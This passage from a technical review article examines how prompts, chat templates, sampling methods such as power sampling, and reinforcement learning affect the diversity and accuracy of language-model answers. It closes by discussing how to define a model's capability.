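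Arabi and colleagues limit this finding to models of that size, since Zhang and colleagues found that larger models benefited more from verbalized sampling. The tasks also differ, because simulating a loaded coin requires accurate probabilities and writing varied jokes does not. The random-text result is also a useful check on Murthy and colleagues' scrambled sentences. A constant string at the start of the prompt gave an error of 0.542, slightly lower than random strings did, so the randomness of the text did not reduce the error here.

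### The text around the request

Chatbot software wraps each message in a chat template before passing it to the model. The template is a fixed layout with special markers for the start and end of each turn, and it is part of the prompt, though users rarely see it. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested five open models on nine tasks, with and without the template. Removing the template increased variety in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For example, a request for random news produced mostly science stories with the template, but the stories also covered sport, health and politics when it was removed.

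With a small Llama model, they also kept the template and added a request to be creative. The first two rows of the table give the average difference in meaning between answers, and the other rows give the entropy of the topics or titles.

| Task | Template | Template and request for creativity | No template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 0.157 | 0.255 | 0.300 |
| Stories from writing prompts | 0.329 | 0.343 | 0.477 |
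| News | 0.32 | 1.58 | 1.68 |
| Travel recommendations | 2.10 | 3.51 | 3.13 |
| Book recommendations | 2.15 | 0.95 | 3.23 |

Asking for creativity increased variety less than removing the template did on every task except travel recommendations, and it made book recommendations much less varied. Raising the temperature increased variety both with and without the template, but the increase was smaller with it.

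These results count against simple instructions as a way to get variety, but not against prompting in general, because deleting the template also changes the prompt. Deleting it also made answers worse. In a comparison that used another model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, answers written with the template won more often. For a Llama model that the researchers trained themselves, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 39% with the template to 24% without it. A version trained from the start on requests without the template scored 44% and was about as varied as the first version with its template removed. The decline therefore seems to come from using a model in a format it was not trained on. Someone with a copy of the weights can remove the template, but a customer of a hosted chatbot usually cannot.

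In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) got more varied answers by inserting only a few words into the output of reasoning models, which write out their thoughts before answering. They started the thoughts with "Okay, the user is asking", translated into one of 14 languages, and the model usually went on thinking in that language. A second insertion switched it back to English for the answer. Each model answered each of 100 open-ended questions 15 times at a temperature of 0.6, and another model judged which answers were really different.

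| Model | Distinct answers, thinking in English | Distinct answers, average of other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.6% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 26.2% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.0% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 38.3% | 46.0% |

For Qwen3-8B, this is a rise from about 4.3 different answers in 15 to about 5.4. Of the 56 combinations of model and language, only Malay with the DeepSeek model gave less variety than English. Average quality, which another model scored out of 100, fell by one to two points. Languages whose internal representations were further from those of English tended to give more variety. Qwen3-8B reached 41.3% with Hebrew but only 29.0% with Chinese.

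Mixing languages across the 15 answers increased variety further, and the advantage grew with the number of samples. Xu and Zhang also tested how many cultural facts and values a model's answers covered. Answers in mixed languages covered more than English answers sampled at a high temperature, and more than answers to an explicit request for diversity.

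## How wording and order change answers that can be checked

Mathematics problems and logic puzzles allow a stricter test of prompts than jokes or book reviews do, because a program can mark the answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) began each prompt with eight solved problems, and included the working that ordinary few-shot prompts left out. Adding the working did not help small models. It raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, according to *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022).

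Wei and colleagues also tested why the working helped. When the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, it scored about the same as with no working, so extra tokens alone were not enough. Putting the working after the answer did not help either, since the model then can't use the working to reach its answer.

Kojima and colleagues dropped the solved problems and began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step". The phrase raised an early OpenAI model's accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. They tried 16 phrases on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems.

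| Phrase at the start of the answer | Accuracy on MultiArith |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7% |
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3% |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| It's a beautiful day. | 13.1% |

Every phrase that led into a worked solution helped, by very different amounts, and none of the others helped meaningfully. Both groups used greedy decoding, so their scores reflect what was typical under each prompt, not how often a hundred samples from the plain prompt would have included a right answer.

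Kojima and colleagues also tried two wordings of the text that asks for the final answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the apparent gain from step-by-step prompting depended entirely on which wording they used. Accuracy rose from 12.7% to 54.8% with one and fell from 54.3% to 52.3% with the other. On MultiArith, the gain was about the same with either wording.

### How much the scores depend on wording

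In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar and colleagues compared prompts that differed only in formatting. Their largest gap in accuracy was 76 percentage points, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews this line of work. It also cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat. These are extreme cases, but they raised the possibility that many test scores reflected the prompt as much as the model.

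Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity came from the scoring. Many multiple-choice tests are scored by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options, not by checking its written reply. This can mislead if the model would have phrased its answer differently. Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. With probability-based scoring, Gemma-2, a small Google model, scored from 25% to 90% on a set of science questions depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model graded the replies for correctness, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

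They also had people mark all 12 replies to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. Every reply got the same mark on 73% of the questions, which supports their view that gaps of 76 points are mostly artefacts. On the other 27%, some templates led to a right answer and others to a wrong one.

A judge model doesn't completely remove the problem. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026) points out that the judge follows its own prompt, whose wording may also matter. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 50 judge prompts to see which features were associated with agreement between judges. Strict format instructions seemed to increase agreement, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after controlling for the prompts' other features.

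Average accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models paraphrases of factual and mathematical questions, and people checked a sample of the paraphrases. Average accuracy usually moved by no more than five points. But on up to 23% of the questions, the model's result on the original wording differed from its most common result across all the wordings. Some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and these changes largely cancelled out. Larger models and models that wrote out long reasoning first were more consistent, but neither was immune to the effect.

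Models that failed a question often got it right in at least one other wording, and Faghih and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have knowledge they don't reliably retrieve. They tried to recover it by having models paraphrase each question before answering. The share of correct answers rose in six of seven models, but the main effect was that the models attempted more questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% and its wrong answers from 39.5% to 68.2%, so a smaller proportion of its attempts succeeded.

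In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects. They tested eight open models on an average of about 20 rewordings of each problem. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, solved 93.4% of GSM8K problems as originally worded. It solved 99.2% in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording.

These figures are less dramatic than they look. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each wording correctly would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. On multiple-choice questions with four options, random guessing would get at least one of 20 wordings right 99.7% of the time, so success on the best wording is almost no evidence of ability. Thakur and colleagues set the temperature to zero to rule out chance, but a trivial change of wording can act much like a new random draw. Adding only whitespace turned 11.7% of correct answers into wrong ones. The missing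 control is to ask the original question 20 times at an ordinary temperature.

There may also be a problem with the set-up. Qwen3-8B scored 48% on the original GSM8K wording in this study but 93% in Faghih and colleagues' study. Both studies used samples of the same benchmark, and different samples could hardly explain a gap that large.

Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning*, compared prompts using the same number of samples for each. Their models had to work out a rule from a few examples and write it as a program. With GPT-4o-mini, raising the temperature improved accuracy only up to about 1.0. In one extra request, they asked the model to list ideas that might help, such as "arithmetic operations" or "counting", and they put a different idea into each later request as a hint. Eight attempts with hints solved, on average, 3.3 to 5.0 percentage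 points more problems than eight attempts without them. Hints gave no consistent benefit with only one attempt, so the gain came from making the attempts differ.

### Puzzles with several right answers

Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, gave six open models problems whose complete sets of solutions were known. Problems with several right answers let researchers study why a model that can solve a problem keeps giving the same solution. When a problem has only one right answer, a wrong reply may mean that the model can't solve it.

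In their main task, five items each take one of five values, and a list of facts rules out some of the pairings. The facts leave exactly two, four or six valid arrangements. The prompt states that any of them is acceptable. A smaller problem of the same kind has Ann, Ben and Cy each taking one of three slots, when Ben can't do the evening. Four timetables work:

| Timetable | Ann | Ben | Cy |
|---|---|---|---|
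| 1 | Morning | Noon | Evening |
| 2 | Noon | Morning | Evening |
| 3 | Evening | Morning | Noon |
| 4 | Evening | Noon | Morning |

Hou and Tang made 32 requests per problem and called the most frequent valid solution the model's default. If a model were equally likely to give each of six solutions, the most frequent one would make up about 26% of the valid answers by chance. The actual share was 28 to 47 percentage points higher. Any two of the six models had the same default on 63% to 91% of these problems, compared with about 30% expected by chance.

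Hou and Tang then tested whether the models could still produce the other solutions. For each one, they added a cue, the smallest set of facts that ruled out all the alternatives. In the timetable problem, the cue "Cy has the morning" would leave only timetable 4. They ranked the solutions by how soon a search through the items in name order would find them. On problems with six solutions, the three models they had studied most closely gave the last-ranked solution in only 4% to 10% of answers without a cue, compared with about 17% for an even spread. With a cue, these models produced the intended solution 95% to 100% of the time, whatever its rank.

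A solution that appears in 4% of answers has a 50% chance of appearing at least once in 17 samples, so on average these solutions could already be found with a modest number of samples. Still, 32 free requests produced only 67% to 78% of the solutions to the six-solution problems.

### Why one solution comes first

In Hou and Tang's explanation, a model's answers look like the output of a search that tries the possibilities in a set order and stops at the first arrangement that works. Suppose a program fills in the timetable by taking people in name order and slots in the order listed. Ann gets the morning, Ben gets noon and Cy gets the evening, which is timetable 1. A program could instead start with the person who has the fewest options, here Ben, as software for such problems often does. Ben then gets the morning and Ann gets noon, which is timetable 2. If the problem listed the slots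 from evening to morning, the same program would give Ben noon and Ann the evening, which is timetable 4.

The fewest-options rule fitted the models' earlier answers better than name order did, but Hou and Tang had developed the explanation from those answers, so they tested it on 48 new problems, each presented in four ways. They recorded the predicted solutions before generating any responses. The two rules predicted different solutions in about 150 of the 192 presentations. In those cases, 42% to 48% of the three main models' responses matched the fewest-options prediction and 11% to 16% matched name order. In all six models, including two that Hou and Tang added after developing the explanation, the fewest-options rule matched more responses than name order, by 26 to 45 percentage points.

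More than half of the new problems had the same structure as earlier ones, with different labels. But when Hou and Tang checked four models on the 20 problems with new structures, the lead was nearly as large, at 25 to 38 points.

Another possible explanation is that the models start with whichever item the problem mentions most. Each fact rules out one option, so the item with the fewest options left also has the most mentions. Hou and Tang separated the two by restating some facts, which added mentions without removing options. The answers still followed the number of options in all four models tested. When Hou and Tang replaced several facts about an item with a single "either this or that" fact, the answers clearly followed the number of options in only two of the four models. The exact rule therefore seems to vary between models.

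The models' answers also depended on the order in which the problem listed the values. Reversing that order, along with the order of the exclusions for each item, raised the share of answers that gave the newly predicted solution by 42 to 49 points in the three main models. Telling a model which order to search in shifted its answers by 39 to 91 points towards the solution that this order reaches first.

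None of this proves that the models search this way internally, and Hou and Tang present the rule only as a way to predict answers. When they fitted a mixture of eight search procedures and uniform random choice to the answers, the procedures accounted for 52% to 80% of them, depending on the model.

### Changing the order and asking for randomness

If the default is simply the first solution found, changing the order from one request to the next should produce different solutions. Hou and Tang measured the spread of valid answers with

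$$\text{breadth}=\frac{1}{B\sum_w q(w)^2}$$

where $B$ is the number of solutions and $q(w)$ is the share of valid answers that give solution $w$. Breadth is 100% when all the solutions are equally common. If a model gives only two of four solutions, equally often, breadth is 50%.

| Change to the request | Change in breadth, percentage points | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the presentation | +28 to +43 | 6 |
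| Specify a random search order | +26 to +49 | 5 |
| List all solutions, then choose one at random | −10 to +24 | 3 |
| Verbalized sampling | about +4 to +13 | 3 |
| Raise the temperature by 0.25 | +2 to +7 | 3 |
| Ask for a random choice | −3 to +2 | 5 |

Shuffling randomly relabelled the values and reordered the facts for every request, then translated the answers back to the original labels. On problems with six solutions, it raised the breadth of Qwen3-1.7B's answers from 41% to 77%, while the share of valid answers fell only slightly, from 98.4% to 97.0%. The figures for verbalized sampling are derived from how far it fell short of shuffling.

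Rewording helped here because it changed the procedure the model appeared to follow. Asking for a random choice didn't change the search order, so the model usually reached the same first solution and reported it. Similarly, the phrases from Kojima and colleagues that helped were those that made the model write out a solution.

Higher temperatures soon made the models pick bad tokens. In two models sampled without truncation, raising the temperature by 0.5 cut the share of valid answers by 87 and 91 points. Hou and Tang also tried larger increases with truncation, but even the highest setting that kept enough answers valid broadened the answers by 27 to 34 points less than shuffling did.

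Shuffling also worked on logic puzzles in ordinary language, though the gains were smaller, at 13 to 31 points. It clearly beat verbalized sampling on these puzzles in two of four models. In the other two, the difference was too small to be sure of, and the program that read the answers often misread those from verbalized sampling.

In Hou and Tang's calendar task, which asked for a meeting time that suited everyone, most models favoured the earliest one. Shuffling the participants, their appointments and the days did not broaden the answers in any model, probably because the order of times in a day doesn't depend on the order of the text. Telling the models to consider the possible times in a random order did broaden the answers, by 14 to 53 points, but in four of the six models the possible loss of valid answers exceeded the limit set in advance. One model gave more varied times when asked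 for a random choice than when given a random order. Someone who wants to change a model's default therefore has to find out which order produces it.

### Lost answers and answers that are not preferred

Hou and Tang's results depend on the difference between answers a model has lost and answers it merely doesn't prefer. An answer is lost if the model no longer produces it under any realistic prompt, and not preferred if the model usually gives something else but produces it when the prompt changes. A count of free answers can't distinguish the two, because both kinds can be missing from the same 32 samples.

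When a model finds an answer after a cue, that is evidence that the answer was not lost, but the cue also makes the problem easier and gives away part of the solution. Half of the solutions to the six-solution problems needed two or three extra facts. A model could pass the test only because it is good at puzzles with a single solution, even if it would never have found that solution when several were available.

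The results from shuffling are better evidence, because a random order contains no information about which solution the experimenter hopes to see. With shuffled presentations, 32 requests produced 99% to 100% of the solutions to the six-solution problems, compared with 67% to 78% without shuffling. A user can also ask for a different solution. Across eight conversations per problem, the first answer and one follow-up in each conversation produced 56% to 75% of all solutions to the two kinds of puzzle.

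When the wanted answer is very rare, finding it can take far fewer extra facts than extra samples. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) studies how to identify a program from examples of what it does, starting from the probabilities a language model gives to different programs. If each new example rules out at least half of the remaining probability, identifying a program with a starting probability of one in a million takes at most 19 examples. Sampling would need about 693,000 attempts for an even chance of producing it. But somebody who knows what the program should do has to supply the examples.

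A failed cue or shuffle doesn't prove that an answer is lost, since another prompt might still produce it. We also can't tell from these experiments whether post-training created the defaults. Hou and Tang tried to include the base version of Olmo 3 7B and two versions trained from it with reinforcement learning alone, but only 7% to 17% of these models' outputs were valid, too few to analyse. In the supervised fine-tuned version, the default already made up 64% of valid answers. Its share rose to 70% after preference training, but the standard instructions in the prompt changed at the same stage, and there was no clear difference when those were held fixed.

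## Whether better sampling can replace prompting

Temperature and truncation are the simplest ways to sample. A program can also generate many answers and keep some of them, rewrite part of an answer, or try several openings. The argument against treating prompts as special is that the model's own distribution may already contain the good answers, so a clever enough program could find them.

In principle this is right. Let $P(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ after the original prompt and $Q(y)$ its probability after a better one. A program can draw answers from $P$ and keep each one with probability

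$$\frac{Q(y)}{M\,P(y)}$$

where $M$ is the largest value of $Q(y)/P(y)$ for any answer. The answers it keeps follow $Q$ exactly, and it needs $M$ draws on average to get one. But if the better prompt makes every token of some 100-token answer 10% more likely, $M$ is at least $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. The program also has to know $Q$, so somebody must already have found the better prompt. A practical substitute for prompting needs a cheaper rule for choosing answers, and one candidate is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer.

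### Sharpening whole answers

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, use the whole-text version of temperature described earlier:

$$\pi_\alpha(y\mid x)=\frac{P(y\mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'}P(y'\mid x)^\alpha}$$

They call this the power distribution. The exponent $\alpha$ is one divided by the temperature, and they usually set it to 4, for a temperature of 0.25.

They prove that ordinary low-temperature sampling does not produce this distribution. The proof compares the weights that the two methods give to a possible next token $t$, where $c$ runs over everything that could follow it:

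$$\text{power: }\sum_c P(t,c)^\alpha\qquad\qquad\text{low temperature: }\Big(\sum_c P(t,c)\Big)^\alpha$$

When weighting a possible next token, the power distribution raises the probability of each continuation to a power and then adds the results, while low-temperature sampling adds the probabilities first and then raises the sum to the power. Low temperature therefore favours tokens with many unlikely continuations, as in the earlier two-token example, while the power distribution favours tokens with a few likely ones.

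*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a toy model that has to add 2 and 2. The model plans first 40% of the time, and when it does, it answers correctly 95% of the time. Otherwise it guesses, and is right 55% of the time.

| Sampling method | Starts by planning | Answers correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 40% | 71% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 16% | 74% |
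| Power distribution, $\alpha=4$ | 55% | 86% |

The low temperature makes the model guess more often because guessing was the more likely first step. The power distribution favours planning because a plan followed by the correct answer was the most likely complete text.

The power distribution keeps whole texts in their original order of probability, but a prompt can change that order. Power sampling can therefore replace a prompt only where the model already tends to rank good answers above bad ones.

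### How the sampler works

Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible texts, so Karan and Du use Markov chain Monte Carlo. Methods of this kind revise a sample again and again, in such a way that the results eventually follow the target distribution. Theirs has four steps:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 0.25.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, keeps everything before it, and has the model rewrite the rest.
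3. The program accepts the new text $y'$ in place of the old text $y$ with probability
$$\min\left(1,\;\frac{P(y')^\alpha}{P(y)^\alpha}\cdot\frac{q(y\mid y')}{q(y'\mid y)}\right)$$
where $q(y'\mid y)$ is the chance of proposing $y'$ when the current text is $y$.
4. After ten rounds of steps 2 and 3, the model adds another block, and the process continues until the answer is complete.

The sum over all texts cancels out of the ratio in step 3, so the program never has to calculate it. The second fraction corrects for the model proposing some rewrites more often than others. If the rewrites came from the model at a temperature of 1, the program would have a $(1/2)^3$, or one in eight, chance of accepting a rewrite that was half as likely as the old passage.

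The method generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling when answers are 679 tokens long, the average in one test. This multiple grows in proportion to answer length.

Karan and Du tested the method on several benchmarks, including MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. They compared it with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

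| Model and test | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

In each row, low temperature alone provides 72% to 77% of the gain from power sampling. The comparison with reinforcement learning is weak for Phi-3.5-mini, because training barely improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse. The Qwen results are more informative. Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and beat it on programming, which the training did not cover. Power sampling also kept more variety, as its pass@k kept rising over repeated attempts at MATH500 while the trained Qwen model's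 levelled off.

### Faster samplers, and doubts about the target

Ji and colleagues prove that the power distribution's next-token probabilities equal the low-temperature probabilities multiplied by a look-ahead factor, which measures how concentrated the possible continuations are. Their program estimates this factor by trying eight continuations from each of eight candidates. Where the original method was slowest, this reduced the time per problem from 2.5 minutes to 0.22.

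*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) has the model write 64 answers at once and occasionally replaces the weaker ones with copies of the stronger ones. On MATH500 this took 1.5 to 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling, compared with 16 to 28 times for the original method, and was slightly more accurate. The model still has to process 64 answers, but a graphics processor can handle them together.

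Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a second paper titled *Reasoning with Sampling*, keep the original method but change where each rewrite begins. The original begins at a random position, which is usually in the middle of a calculation, and rewriting from there leaves the overall approach unchanged. They begin where the entropy of the next token jumps, which suggests that there is a real choice about how to continue. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 67.4% to 71.9%.

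It is less clear that these gains come from the power distribution itself. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that in one run of Power-SMC the 64 final answers shared only six distinct beginnings, far too few to represent that distribution. They also tried a cruder method that writes 16 answers and, every 64 tokens, keeps copies of only the four most likely so far. It scored 70.0% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, against 70.6% for Power-SMC. Selecting likely answers doesn't seem to explain all of the gains, though. Zhou and colleagues' sampler scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons with choosing the most likely of several finished answers, using about the same number of tokens.

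Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the power distribution directly. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B improved from 75.4% at low temperature to 78.4%, but the base model collapsed into answers that were too short. Short texts have an advantage because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A 20-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.9 is about 7 times as likely as a 200-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.98, even though each token in the longer answer is more likely. With $\alpha$ at 4, the ratio rises to about 2,300. A sampler that reached its target might therefore do worse than one that fell short.

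Sharpening can also make voting less accurate. In voting, a program samples several solutions and takes the most common answer. Suppose a model can reach the right answer in three ways, each with probability 0.2, and a wrong answer in one way, with probability 0.4. Without sharpening, the right answer has a 60% share and wins the vote, but with $\alpha$ at 4 the wrong answer's share rises to 84%. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that power sampling lowered the accuracy of voting in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 percentage points.

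### A harder test

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried the original power sampler on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest that is much harder than MATH500. These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Problems | Greedy decoding | Temperature 0.6 | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 13.33% | 9.58% | 13.75% |
| AIME 2022 to 2024 | 11.11% | 10.00% | 10.00% |

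The apparent gain on the 2025 AIME problems is ten more correct answers out of 240, and greedy decoding did almost as well with a fraction of the computation. Power sampling also raised the share of AIME responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, under a limit of 8,192 tokens. With the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, power sampling scored below greedy decoding on both the 2024 and 2025 problems.

Zhou and colleagues got better results with power sampling on AIME 2026. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 3.2% at a temperature of 1, 6.4% at 0.25, 9.5% with the original power sampler and 10.3% with theirs. The baseline explains part of the disagreement, because a temperature of 0.6 already sharpens the distribution, but it can't explain the gain over a temperature of 0.25. The two tests also used different problems and length limits. Power sampling may therefore help on some hard problems, but all of these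 scores are far below what reinforcement learning achieved in Zhang, Lu and colleagues' experiments.

Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.00% to 19.32%. To locate the source of this gain, Zhang, Lu and colleagues ran the base and trained models side by side on the same text. The base model wrote the answer, but wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, they inserted the trained model's choice. This happened at only about 4% of tokens, yet accuracy rose to 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training.

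Accuracy depended on which tokens were inserted as well as where. When the program started the answer with "Alright", as the trained model does, and then used the base model's most probable token wherever the two models' choices differed, accuracy was 14.74%. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" by a fixed rule cut its accuracy to 4.48%. Most of the inserted tokens in the successful answers the researchers examined were ordinary changes of wording. Greedy decoding of the base model would never produce these tokens, and random sampling would have to pick the right ones at the right points.

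### Opening the answer differently

The first token of an answer can affect whether a model reasons step by step. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024), Wang and Zhou tried several of the most likely first tokens and continued greedily from each. Some continuations contained step-by-step reasoning, although they had not prompted the model for it. Their method, chain-of-thought decoding, then favours the answer in which the model is most confident, measured by the difference in probability between the two most likely answer tokens.

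In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) started Olmo-3-7B's answers with two fixed tokens, one for a full stop and two line breaks and the other for "Okay". This raised accuracy on the MATH500 problems from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. The tokens made answers longer, but they still improved accuracy when the researchers cut all answers off at the same length.

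Changing the temperature could not have had this effect. The full-stop token ranked second after the prompt, so no temperature can make it appear more than half the time. "Okay" on its own worked nearly as well, at 74.9%, but its average rank was 542nd, and no temperature can give a token at that rank a probability above about 0.2%. But ordinary repeated sampling could easily find the two-token opening. The base model began with it 14% of the time, so five samples have a better than even chance of including it. Reinforcement learning raised the rate from 14% to 65%.

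A fixed opening works by conditioning, just as a prompt does, so a program that tries different openings is in effect searching for a prompt. In the later part of Olmo's training data, "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and retrained the model. Starting an answer with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% accuracy on MATH500, compared with 2.4% with the original data. This fits the Bayesian account of prompting. The base model had also already trained on many worked solutions, so its reasoning did not come only from ordinary web text.

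It is still unclear how much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from the opening words of an answer. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B matched its trained counterpart on mathematics when its answers started with "Alright" and a comma. Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that "Alright" recovered only 35% of the gain for Qwen3-4B on AIME. Wang and colleagues used a larger model and allowed answers of up to 31,744 tokens, nearly four times the limit in the other study.

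### Whether training adds new solutions

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training mainly makes models quicker to find solutions they could already reach.

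Others replied that the training had been too short or too narrow. Liu and colleagues trained for longer in *ProRL* (2025) and reported that the trained model could solve some tasks that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Yuan and colleagues argued in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) that models learn new skills through reinforcement learning by combining old ones.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 120 AIME problems, and included their hybrid of the two Qwen3-4B models.

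| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 20.8% | 29.6% | 29.7% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The base model found a correct answer about as often in four attempts as the trained model did in one, and by 256 attempts the trained model no longer had a lead. Some of the later successes may be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and the program checked only the final answer, so random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems within 256 attempts. Luck probably helps the base model more, because its answers vary more.

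The hybrid's six-point lead at 256 attempts suggests that the trained model's choices are more useful than its own pass@k indicates. Mixing complete answers from the two models did not produce this lead. A mixture with 92% of its answers from the trained model solved 61.45% of the problems. The hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. Zhang, Lu and colleagues do not take the hybrid's result as proof that training created new solutions.

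The two sides disagree less than they seem to. As with prompts, making a very rare solution more likely can bring it within practical reach, so the solution can count as one the model already had or as a new one. Sharpening can do this on a smaller scale. When Talwar and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Qwen model towards a mild power distribution ($\alpha = 1.5$), its pass@k rose at large $k$, although stronger sharpening lowered it.

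### What each method costs

Other sampling methods can often get answers that no temperature setting makes typical, for example by choosing among complete answers or restarting from a different opening. Each method has drawbacks, though, and some need access that a user may not have.

| Method | Computation | Access | How it selects answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | One full answer per attempt | Text of the answers | A checker |
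| Power sampling | From 1.5 to 28 times the usual time on MATH500 | Token probabilities, and the ability to continue a partial answer | The model's own probabilities |
| Fixed opening | A search, then little extra per answer | The ability to start the model's answer | Agreement among answers during the search |
| Reinforcement learning | A training run, then ordinary sampling | The weights | A checker during training |

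Wang and colleagues generated 9,600 answers to choose the best of 20 openings, with 16 answers per opening on each of 30 problems, although they could then use that opening on every test. Power sampling needs no checker, but it relies on likely answers being good, and on AIME they often weren't.

Repeated sampling makes no such assumption, but the AIME figures for 256 attempts show only that a correct answer was among them. An evaluator who sees only the text of the answers and can't check them can still reword the prompt, or take a vote if the answers are short enough to compare.

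## Telling a capability drawn out from one put in

When a reworded prompt turns a wrong answer into a right one, the evaluator has to decide whether the model could already produce the right answer or the new prompt contained part of it. That depends on what it means for a model to have a capability, and researchers disagree about this.

### Three definitions of capability

The narrowest definition covers only what a model does by default. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items. A single failure doesn't rule out a capability, because it could come from ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) requires a minimum probability of success within a computing budget, which excludes lucky guesses. *Inferring Capabilities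 from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) estimates capabilities from how performance varies with the features of test items.

If a tester uses only one prompt, the capability they measure will depend on that prompt. PaLM, for instance, solved about three times as many GSM8K problems when the examples in its prompt showed the intermediate steps, but it would be odd to say that PaLM gained and lost an ability as the prompt changed.

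A much broader definition counts as a capability anything that a prompt, a sampling method or further training can make the model do within a stated budget. This suits a tester who worries about misuse, since criminals can search for prompts too. The tester then has to ask whether those criminals could search harder or better, which Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats as a comparison of labour and skills. But with a generous budget the definition becomes too broad, because a developer with enough examples can teach a model almost anything, and the definition would credit the original model with skills that came from the training.

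Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt a definition many philosophers accept, that a person is able to do something if she would do it if she tried. Models may not try to do anything in the ordinary sense, so Harding and Sharadin replace trying with a condition on what best explains the output. On their account, a model can add if, under some choice of prompt and sampling method, it reliably gets the sum right whenever its output is best explained as directed at adding.

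They include this condition because success under some prompt isn't enough. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but the model has only repeated a number. Harding and Sharadin suggest changing the input in two ways. If the model is adding, its answer should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24, but stay the same when the tester replaces the plus sign with the word "plus". The model that repeats 57 fails the first check, and a model told to give a random number between 50 and 60 would usually fail the second. The tester discards outputs that fail either check and measures accuracy on the rest.

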